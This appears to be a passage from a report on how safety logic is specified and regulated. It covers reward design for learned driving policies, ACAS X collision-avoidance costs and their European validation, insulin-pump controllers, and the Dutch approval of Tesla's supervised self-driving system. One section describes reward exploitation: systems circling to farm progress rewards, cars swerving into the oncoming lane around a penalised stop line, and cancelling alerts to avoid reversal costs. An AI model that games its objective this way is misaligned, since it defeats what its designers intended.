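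$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a drive. Take an invented reward that gives 100 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 100 for a crash. Staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −50, so $p$ is one third. This reward favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly two trips out of three, or about once every 10 kilometres. For the reward to demand a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points. With a penalty below 50, crashing halfway would be better than staying parked.

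By this measure, even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, and all of them came from research projects rather than products. But the crash penalties were so low that they are very unlikely to reflect anyone's considered view of how bad a crash is.

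A low crash penalty can help early in training, when a network crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or keeping the penalty low at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, engineers would record the true penalty separately from the one they use to help training. None of the papers examined in detail recorded the two separately.

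At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded a style of driving instead of a result, for instance by favouring a car that stays near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Other checks test whether the reward omits outcomes, such as passenger comfort, or counts any twice.

All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. The ACAS X team did much the same, but this is riskier with reinforcement learning, because a reward tuned for one learning algorithm and training length may produce different behaviour when either changes.

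### Exploiting the reward

An optimiser maximises the reward it is given, which may not produce the behaviour the designers wanted. Knox and colleagues describe a typical loophole, in which a system rewarded for progress learns to go in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching its destination. The simulated cars in Tartu exploited another loophole when they swung into the oncoming lane to get around a penalised stop line. To test for a loophole, engineers can take a recorded drive with the unwanted behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the scores of the two versions. If the version with the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrongly specified.

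Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. Less obvious ones are more likely to remain. For example, the car in the racing game was rewarded for keeping to the middle of the track, so it never learned the fastest line through the bends.

Dynamic programming exploits a badly chosen cost just as thoroughly as a neural network does. In collision avoidance, for example, if reversing an advisory has a cost but cancelling one does not, a system can avoid the reversal cost by cancelling a climb, waiting a second and then ordering a descent. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, added a penalty for ending an alert to prevent this.

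Cone and colleagues applied the ACAS X tuning method to a learned policy. Their network can command vertical and horizontal manoeuvres together, whereas a table that did the same would be impractically large. An earlier version had performed worse than ACAS Xu, partly because nobody had tuned its reward. They fixed the cost of an NMAC at 1 and used a surrogate model to search for better values of the other three costs. They then cut the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.0007 and raised the reversal cost from 0.05 to about 0.087.

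| System | NMACs per 1,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original reward | 6.2 | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, tuned reward | 2.4 | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.98 | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning the reward cut the network's NMAC rate by 61%, but the network still had about 2.4 times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu. If anything, the comparison favours the network, because the researchers tested it on the same encounters they had used to tune its reward.

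Training with the same reward did not always produce the same behaviour. Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each setting, which differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples. With one setting, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. The search kept returning to such unstable settings because it treated the variation between networks as a sign of a region worth exploring, and the researchers had to choose some settings by hand. Dynamic programming gives the same table every time from the same model and costs. With the learned policy, knowing every cost was not enough to predict whether the system would alert in a fifth of encounters or in nearly all of them.

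Cone and colleagues also chose the search weights mainly for practical reasons, rather than to express values. They gave the NMAC rate a weight of 0.05 and the alert rate 0.80 to steer the search away from the many trained networks that alerted in almost every encounter. They suspect that the training encounters caused some of this excess caution. About 40% of those encounters would have ended in an NMAC if the aircraft had done nothing, far more than in real traffic. If they are right, the mix of examples acted as a further cost, as it does in imitation learning.

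### Recovering costs from behaviour

Since people find it hard to write a good reward, researchers have tried to learn one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function $R$ under which the expert's policy $\pi^*$ is at least as good as any other:

$$J_R(\pi^*) \ge J_R(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward. Many reward functions satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy is then equally good, and doubling a suitable reward gives another suitable one. Methods therefore need another rule to choose among them. This ambiguity exists even if the expert is perfectly rational, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's result it is worse if the expert may be irrational.

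In the alert example, suppose an observer sees the system wait when the collision probability is 3% and alert at once when it is 7%. The threshold is between those values and equals $5c$, so the alert cost $c$ is between 0.006 and 0.014, and one NMAC is worth between about 70 and 170 alerts. But the factor of 5 assumes that the designers expected pilots always to obey. If they expected pilots to obey half the time, the threshold is $10c$, and an NMAC is worth between about 140 and 330 alerts. Watching more encounters would narrow each range, but the observer still couldn't recover the costs without knowing how often the designers expected pilots to obey.

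The other common method asks people to compare pairs of drives and fits a reward that agrees with their choices. A standard assumption is that a person prefers drive A to drive B with probability

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how consistent the person is. Lepird simulated fallible experts with essentially this formula. A person choosing between two drives sees only what happened in each of them, though. If one car took a one-in-a-million risk and got away with it, both drives end safely and the risk may be invisible. Lepird's experts compared whole designs with measured rates, which is a much better way to find out how they value rare events.

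Learning the reward also leaves some choices with the engineers. Knox and colleagues point out that in the traditional methods, engineers still pick the attributes, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the data determine only the weights. A neural network can learn the attributes too, but there is no obvious way to tell whether the result is right without already knowing the true objective. The checks for written rewards can partly test a learned one, for example by showing whether it scores a crash higher than a parked car.

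### Does writing the costs down make them public?

Defenders of explicit models can argue that these models make value judgements visible. For example, pilot associations could influence how ACAS X balanced safety against alerts before the system flew.

One counterargument is that few outsiders could use the numbers in a cost table. Some of the ACAS X costs compensate for flaws in the model, and even the designers had to run simulations to learn what changing a cost would do. Written costs are also not always published. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described its reward and the related settings, and Lepird withheld the names of the metrics. Lepird's list of the groups consulted also does not include passengers or air traffic controllers.

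The reply is right about the raw numbers, but outsiders can judge a cost table's results without reading the table. They can consider, for example, whether 68 fewer NMACs are worth 14,000 more alerts, as in the comparison of pilot models. An explicit model allows such alternatives to be produced quickly. Castle's slides allow five minutes to compute a new table and 20 to simulate it, so a regulator could ask for ten versions and compare them. Cone and colleagues needed six hours to train a network for each setting, and could not be sure that a second network trained with the same reward would behave the same way. Explicit costs therefore make a public decision easier, but only if someone publishes the outcomes of the alternatives along with the costs.

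Public bodies sometimes set prices of this kind. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing a driving reward in money, using figures such as the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Comfort, delay and the anxiety of other road users are harder to price. Slides hosted by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, list publicly acceptable cost functions as an area that still needs work. They also show that the same traffic scene can count as safe or unsafe depending on the assumptions.

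## What did regulators require before accepting optimised logic?

Regulators required manufacturers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, to reproduce a prescribed logic. They relied on very large simulations for evidence that this logic was at least as good as that of TCAS II, the older system. More than six years passed between the technical standard for ACAS Xa in October 2018 and the European law in March 2025 that lets airliners carry it instead of TCAS II.

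### From standard to law

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, wrote the standard with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. RTCA calls it DO-385 and EUROCAE calls it ED-256. The standard prescribes the collision avoidance logic itself, while many other standards state what a product must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) contrast it with a planned European standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Manufacturers will validate those systems against performance requirements, whereas for TCAS and ACAS X they have to show that they have implemented specific code. According to RTCA's *SC147 WG75 Minutes 2024 10 03* (2024), buyers of an ACAS X standard would soon also get source code for it.

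The first manufacturers to implement the standard found problems in it. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* corrected the affected requirements and tests, and added changes requested by the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. A revision of the logic called Change Proposal 1 followed. In February 2020 the FAA issued TSO-C219, a technical standard order covering the revised logic. It sets the minimum requirements an equipment maker must meet to get a unit approved. RTCA's *SC147 WG75 2023 03 16 Minutes* (2023) record that the standards committees met that March to consider a new edition, DO-385A.

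ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets standards that its member states write into their own law. Its Amendment 91 then introduced ACAS Xa as an alternative to version 7.1 of TCAS II. In January 2022, the EU was preparing its position on the amendment (European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022)). European law still named only version 7.1, so an aircraft with ACAS Xa would not have been allowed to fly in the airspace covered by that law.

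EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed the change, and the public sent 315 comments on collision avoidance, none of them about the wording of the regulations. One comment asked EASA to make ACAS Xa compulsory on new aircraft. EASA declined in *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) because nobody had shown that the improvement was large enough to justify a requirement. It expected some gain in safety but mostly operational benefits, since fewer advisories mean fewer disrupted flights.

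*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* took effect on 10 March 2025 and requires either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. It does not cover unmanned aircraft. In April 2025, the forthcoming members of the ACAS X family had no approval for European airspace, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

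American operating rules already accepted ACAS Xa. The FAA also stopped taking new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022, according to its presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). A manufacturer with a new design for the American market therefore has little choice but to build ACAS Xa, even though airlines don't have to buy it.

### Missing, incorrect and false advisories

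Aviation regulators sort equipment failures by how bad the consequences could be, from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". The worse the class, the rarer the failure must be and the more rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software.

For TCAS II equipment, the FAA's orders listed only one failure, the loss of the whole function. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil. The business jet's transponder and TCAS were not working, its crew had not noticed, and neither aircraft received an advisory. Accidents like this led the FAA to pay more attention to failures that give the crew no warning. TSO-C219 puts three kinds of wrong advisory into classes:

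| Failure | Meaning | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Missing advisory | None, or a late one, when there is a threat | Hazardous |
| Incorrect advisory | The wrong instruction for the threat | Hazardous |
| False advisory | An instruction when there is no threat | Major |

Software that could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew must meet Level B, the second strictest of five levels in the aviation software standard DO-178C. Developers must trace the code back to written requirements, and their tests must run every statement and take every branch in both directions. The FAA allows these failures to be somewhat more frequent than usual for their class, because pilots also look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart, but manufacturers may not cite those safeguards to classify the failure as minor. Maggard reports that some applicants, and some of the FAA's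 own certification offices, had done so.

These rules compare a unit with its specification. If the logic table gives no advisory in a close encounter because alerting has a worse expected score than staying silent, a unit that stays silent is working correctly. If a corrupted table entry makes another unit stay silent where the standard requires a climb, that is a hazardous failure, although the danger to the passengers may be the same. Level B gives good assurance that a unit reproduces the table but no assurance that the table is good, so regulators relied on simulation to assess the table.

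### Thirty billion flight hours

The FAA validated ACAS Xa for American airspace. Because European traffic is different, EASA used a separate study, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, started from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The data contained about 1.6 million encounters close enough that they might have set off an alert, in the air or on the ground. Where an aircraft had reported a TCAS advisory, EUROCONTROL removed the advisory's effect from the flight path, so that manoeuvres made in response to TCAS would not improve the new logic's results.

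The researchers built an encounter model called CREME from these recordings, adapting an American model, to generate enough dangerous encounters for testing. For the safety tests, they used 22,876 recorded encounters and made the aircraft in every generated encounter pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. When two aircraft come that close, the exact horizontal distance is largely due to chance, and ACAS Xa changes only the vertical distance.

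Researchers generated nine million encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Running them with different combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour took about 140 million simulations and three months of cloud computing. The simulated pilots responded with the fixed delay that the TCAS II rules assume, which may slightly favour TCAS II over a system built for varying delays. In a second set of runs, one of the two pilots ignored the advisory.

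The researchers judged the results against criteria that the European research programme SESAR drew up in 2015. Most of these compare ACAS Xa with TCAS II, for example by requiring at least 5% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs). EUROCONTROL treated the criteria as a guide and looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse.

| Measure | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
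| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the advisory | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Advisories in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, 5,000–13,500 ft | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Deviations of over 300 ft, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 99 |

With no system on board, the encounters led to 3,835 NMACs. About 190 of these would remain with TCAS II, and between 140 and 160 with ACAS Xa. The safety gain of 16% to 24% that EUROCONTROL reports is the reduction from the TCAS II figure. The 24% applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its position by a system called ADS-B, which gives ACAS Xa better tracking data. When one pilot ignored the advisory, ACAS Xa left 47% fewer NMACs than TCAS II.

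When both aircraft had a system and both pilots complied, ACAS Xa and TCAS II were about equally safe, with risk ratios below 0.2%. The gain therefore comes from encounters in which only one aircraft is avoiding the other, because the second has no system or its pilot doesn't comply.

The 60% figure for the cut in advisories comes from replaying the radar recordings. In encounters generated from a second version of the model, the cut was about 45%. EUROCONTROL generally trusted the recordings more when the two disagreed. Much of the reduction came in encounters where an aircraft climbs or descends towards another and levels off 1,000 feet away as planned, a common source of nuisance advisories. ACAS Xa gave 86% fewer advisories in such encounters.

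### Where TCAS II did better

ACAS Xa at least partly failed two of the ten criteria that SESAR had called essential. One required a corrective advisory in at least 95% of very close encounters. TCAS II issued one in 97% of them and ACAS Xa in 85%. In all the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories. Working groups from the two standards bodies accepted the lower rate as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL recommended using training material to tell pilots to expect no advisory in some of these slow encounters.

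The other failure occurred in encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet in which both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa caused some NMACs in these encounters. In several of them, one aircraft was chasing the other vertically, and ACAS Xa issued an advisory to level off on the far side of the other aircraft's altitude, which left the two much closer together. When the other aircraft had no ADS-B and sensor noise was at the maximum the standard allows, the total risk in this altitude band, including encounters with unequipped aircraft, was 39% higher than with TCAS II.

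EUROCONTROL argued that a benefit elsewhere makes up for this. In that band, the risk ratio with two equipped aircraft rises by at most 0.1 percentage points when both pilots comply. When one pilot ignores the advisory, it falls by 1.8 points. ACAS Xa is therefore safer if more than about one pilot in 18 fails to comply, and operational studies suggest that more do. The break-even point is approximate because the calculation applies a figure for the whole airspace to a single altitude band. With ACAS Xa, crews who always comply accept a very small extra risk in exchange for much better protection when the other crew does not.

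ACAS Xa also did worse than TCAS II on several less important measures. In 104 encounters with unequipped aircraft, compared with 71 for TCAS II, it failed to give the crew the usual warning of nearby traffic at least five seconds before an advisory. It gave six advisories to aircraft that were already levelling off at the gentle rate ICAO recommends, while TCAS II gave one. European radar had recorded too few three-aircraft encounters to build a model from, so EUROCONTROL relied on American simulations for those. It concluded that ACAS Xa was acceptable for European operations, provided that it was monitored in service.

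### Flight tests and actual use

The FAA began flying ACAS Xa prototypes in staged encounters in 2013. Flight trials are useful mainly for checking how the system tracks other aircraft, since real antennas and radio interference are hard to simulate. EUROCONTROL describes the tracking tests as covering tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials. Trials of that length can't measure how safe the logic is, because ACAS Xa would give only about one advisory every 19,000 flight hours in ordinary traffic (638 in 12 million hours), so a trial might produce only a handful.

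They can also miss tracking faults. EUROCONTROL cites two recent faults in TCAS II equipment that careful validation missed and that took more than a year to find and correct. This is one reason it wants ACAS Xa monitored throughout its service life.

It is harder to establish whether airliners carry ACAS Xa today. In September 2023, three and a half years after the FAA issued TSO-C219, Maggard reported that the agency had granted no approvals under it and received no applications. In May 2026, an article from the International Federation of Airworthiness said the system was already in use and replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. Both could be true if manufacturers got approvals in between. But the article is not an approval record, and the European regulation shows only that airlines are allowed to use ACAS Xa.

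*Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, March 2026), a NASA study of 12 airline and business jet pilots, weakly suggests that ACAS Xa was still unfamiliar. The researchers began each session by explaining ACAS Xa and recorded the pilots' experience in hours flown with TCAS II. Twelve pilots are far too few to rule out that some airlines were using ACAS Xa. Permission to fly it is well documented, but its routine use on airliners remains unconfirmed.

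### Changing two numbers after approval

The NASA study was part of an attempt to change the approved logic. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington. Like TCAS II, ACAS Xa gives no advisories close to the ground. Its limits are 900 feet for descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for climbing ones, and an engineer could edit both in a minute.

Approving the edit takes much longer. In June 2025 the standards committee commissioned a report, due a year later, on whether to lower the limits without causing too many unnecessary alerts. According to RTCA, members expected to need substantial work on how pilots would react. Rorie and Sadler tested limits of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure in hypothetical scenarios. All 12 pilots wanted the present limits changed, provided that unnecessary alerts did not rise drastically, and seven of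 them suggested 500 feet for approaches. The researchers caution that they had presented the study as a response to the Washington collision and that every scenario involved a genuine threat. The pilots therefore did not experience the unnecessary alerts that lower limits could cause.

### Insulin pumps and virtual patients

Medical regulators have also accepted optimised logic. In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. Some of these controllers use *model predictive control*. They contain a written model of how insulin affects glucose, predict the next hour or more, and choose the doses that minimise a cost. A simple version is

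$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (G_k - G^*)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (u_k - u_b)^2$$

where $G_k$ is the predicted glucose level at step $k$, $G^*$ the target, $u_k$ the dose and $u_b$ the patient's usual background dose. A larger $\lambda$ makes the controller more reluctant to depart from that dose. The controller gives the first dose, takes a new reading and solves the problem again. Too much insulin can be fatal and nobody can take it back out, so practical controllers add strict limits on the dose.

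Developers used to test such controllers on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Their responses to insulin vary widely, and a few laboratory animals could not reproduce that range.

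The simulator replaced only animal testing. Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that uses model predictive control, was tested in a three-month trial with about 240 people before the FDA cleared it in January 2022. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose by 15.6 percentage points in children and 9.3 in adults, although the trial had no separate control group. Human trials are practical for insulin pumps because glucose control, unlike collision avoidance, can be measured every day in every patient.

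In 2016 the FDA approved a Medtronic pump whose controller reacts to the size, duration and rate of change of the glucose error, without optimising over a model of the patient. The FDA therefore did not require model predictive control.

### The method or the table?

EUROCONTROL's simulator gave the logic both aircraft's positions every second and recorded the resulting advisories. The test does not depend on dynamic programming and was also used on TCAS II, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. When ACAS Xa did worse, the researchers found the reason by examining individual encounters rather than the cost function. The European criteria did not require formal proofs, although such proofs had exposed faults in an earlier version of the table.

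Regulators accepted one fixed logic, with its table and its online costs, rather than the method of computing safety logic from a model. Every unit has to match the standard, so a manufacturer cannot change an alert cost, solve the model again and install the result. The FAA validated Change Proposal 1 separately.

The method still helped ACAS Xa pass, because its designers could retune the cost function whenever a version fell short. Regulators did not count that advantage in the final test.

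A neural network with fixed weights is also a fixed function. EUROCONTROL's test could be used unchanged on a network that did the same job from the same inputs, and a standard could publish the network's weights just as it publishes a table. In a much smaller test of this kind, Cone and colleagues' network had more than twice as many NMACs as ACAS Xu, so the obstacle was performance, not the lack of a test. Either a network or a table could pass and still fail in rare situations that millions of random encounters never produce.

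A network that drives from camera images is harder to test this way. The ACAS Xa logic takes in a few numbers about each aircraft, and an encounter model can generate realistic values for all of them. For a camera network, the nine million encounters would have to be nine million realistic videos, and any flaw in the images could change the result.

The planned European standard for detect-and-avoid systems would suit learned logic better because it sets performance requirements instead of prescribing code. A manufacturer could in principle meet those requirements with a neural network. It would then have to produce its own validation evidence, whereas for ACAS Xa public bodies produced this evidence once for everyone. It would also have to satisfy software rules under which engineers are expected to trace each piece of code to a written requirement.

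## What have regulators accepted from learned systems?

On 10 April 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and in cities, using an end-to-end network that learned largely by imitating human drivers. The driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible for what the car does. Some US states let learned systems carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Aviation authorities have been more cautious and are still working out what evidence they would need to approve them.

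### Tesla's exemption from the rules

Cars in Europe need approval before they go on the road. UN Regulation 171 limits what a driver assistance system may do, and Tesla's system exceeds several of those limits. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which lets one country provisionally approve a new technology that conflicts with existing rules, provided it is equally safe. Other countries may then recognise the approval. For approval across the whole EU, the European Commission drafts a decision and a committee of member states votes on it.

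The vote affects more than Tesla. If the Commission authorises an exempted technology, Article 40 obliges it to start adapting the rules themselves, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, makes this point in its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

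Tesla's *Article 39*, the safety evidence the company later put online, presents the conflict as one between learning and rules. It says the network's way of choosing a path is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". But the five exemptions Tesla requested all concern behaviour:

1. On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres itself and stop reminding the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver.
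2. It may do the same on all other roads.
3. It may start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver about inattention.
4. It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. It may exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

The regulation does not prohibit learned driving. A hand-written program could also break every one of these limits, and engineers can keep a network within them by restricting its output. Tesla's underlying objection is that the limits prevent the network from driving the way it learned to from its training data.

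### What the Dutch regulator tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. According to Electrek (2026), the test programme included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and 4,500 scenarios on test tracks. Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that RDW itself made over 1,000 test runs, totalling more than 3,000 hours, and that its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent European Teslas that did not have it.

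By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words. That is stronger evidence than the test programme. At the rate Tesla reports for manual driving in Europe, the same distance would produce about four major collisions, roughly those severe enough to set off an airbag. RDW's statement does not define "relevant", but if the word covers all such collisions, zero is unlikely to be luck alone.

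Tesla's own test fleet had driven 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. This proves little, because human drivers of European Teslas would average about 0.2 major and 0.6 minor collisions over that distance, and so would have none a little under half the time.

### Three baselines for one collision rate

For a larger sample, Tesla used North American data from 2025, covering 1.9 billion miles driven with the system on. The result depends heavily on which manually driven Teslas are used for comparison. The table shows the system's rate of major collisions divided by the rate for each of three such groups, so a figure below 1 favours the system.

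| Road | Older North American Teslas without active safety features | North American Teslas with them | European Teslas with them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.18 | 0.55 | 1.00 (0.83–1.21) |
| Main road | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.57 (0.39–0.84) |
| Urban through road | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.84 (0.72–1.00) |
| Local street | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.96 (0.72–1.29) |

The first column compares new cars with old ones that have no automatic emergency braking, so some of the improvement it attributes to the network came from other equipment. The last column is probably too harsh, because it compares the system on American roads with people on European ones, where manually driven Teslas have roughly 40% fewer major collisions than in America. The middle column is the fairest, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic density, weather,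 time of day or difficulty of the situation. If people take over in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the manual figures include the hardest driving.

All three columns also measure the network and its human supervisor together. If a driver brakes in time to correct the network's mistake, the mile is counted as safe. That is a reasonable way to assess a supervised product, but a regulator can't use it to determine how the network would perform alone.

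Tesla published European customer data in September. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports 12 collisions in more than 100 million kilometres across five countries, which Tesla calculated as 4.1 times fewer than with manual driving. With only 12 collisions, random variation alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 8 times fewer. When drivers choose to use the system also affects this comparison.

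### The driver as a safety component

RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance because it monitors the driver strictly. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, though not necessarily on it. An inattentive driver gets escalating warnings and temporarily loses access to the system if they remain inattentive.

ETSC's *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, argues that drivers pay less attention as a system appears more capable. On 31 March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes. ETSC wanted evidence that driver monitoring limits this loss of attention over months of ordinary driving. Test drivers can't easily provide that evidence because they know they are there to look for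 mistakes.

Tesla reports that its system made 513 million lane changes in North America, 2.5% of them within seven seconds of an attention warning. Tesla cites this as evidence that drivers are attentive, and for most lane changes it may be. But that 2.5% is nearly 13 million lane changes made soon after the car had detected a possible lapse in attention. The third exemption allows such manoeuvres in Europe, though the rate there may differ because these figures come from the North American monitoring system.

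Finland's transport agency said Tesla's Full Self-Driving often made safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether a driver could take back control safely after a sudden mistake, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*.

### Speeding by design

Human drivers often exceed the speed limit, and a network that imitates them can learn to do so too. Tesla defended this by comparing the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic instead of the legal limit. It used 708 samples of European driving in which the car was over the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it.

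The Swedish Transport Administration objected to this in a letter of 30 April, which Mannes and Roy report in *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. It recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. The Administration argued that systematic speeding by automated cars would weaken both the law and the safety benefits that people expect from automation. Just Auto notes that a different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden on the committee. The Agency had raised its own concerns with Tesla and RDW.

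After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the maximum setting for exceeding the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Jakobi adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Regulators changed one of the system's trade-offs by asking for a different number, much as the ACAS X team changed an alert cost. They could do this because speed is easy to measure and cap. The space the car leaves a cyclist is harder to reduce to a single setting.

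### Unpublished safety data

RDW has not published its test results or explained how it measured safety. Its general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (ARY News, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). RDW says it must by law protect commercially sensitive information. Emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla pressed for secrecy from late 2024 onwards and at one point declined to send more information until RDW clarified how it would withhold a document. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets.

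In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it called it "at least as safe". It released no figures to support either claim. Norway's road authority, which had seen some of the Dutch data, told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than the Dutch data does.

Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to keep the details of the tests on Tesla's system secret. Outsiders have the company's analysis and the regulator's conclusion, but not the tests behind that conclusion. For ACAS Xa, EUROCONTROL published even the unfavourable results, so outsiders can dispute its judgement.

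ETSC had also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other EU countries, and whether it had considered two open US investigations. ETSC wanted public discussion before any vote because the committee meets in private.

### Where the EU decision stands

In early December 2026 the EU had not yet decided whether to authorise Tesla's driver-assistance software. The committee was due to vote on 15 December (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had opposed an earlier version, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Germany's transport minister had already backed approval in October (Stan,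 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

By then, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, and Tesla had renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. According to a Commission letter that Jakobi cites, everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary before EU-wide approval. If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals lapse after six months.

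### UN rules for cars that need no supervisor

Regulation 171 covers only systems that a human supervises. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems, which handle the whole driving task themselves in the conditions they are designed for.

The rules require a manufacturer to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Inspectors audit the company's safety management, which covers how it identifies hazards, controls changes and acts on lessons from incidents. Tests on tracks and public roads then check the claims in the safety case. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulator is credible. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities.

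The system must be free of *unreasonable risk*, which ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. This definition sets no numerical limit, so two careful authorities could examine the same car and disagree about whether its remaining risk is unreasonable. The European criteria for ACAS Xa, by contrast, included numerical targets that a reader could check the logic against.

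The UN rules don't prescribe how a manufacturer produces the driving behaviour. It may write rules, solve a POMDP or train a network end to end, but the choice affects the safety case it has to defend. The case for an explicit model can include the model's probabilities and costs, whereas the case for a learned policy has to rest more on the choice of training data, on test results and on monitoring after release.

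### Driverless cars in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, instead of obtaining type approval as they must in Europe. NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a safety defect. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads.

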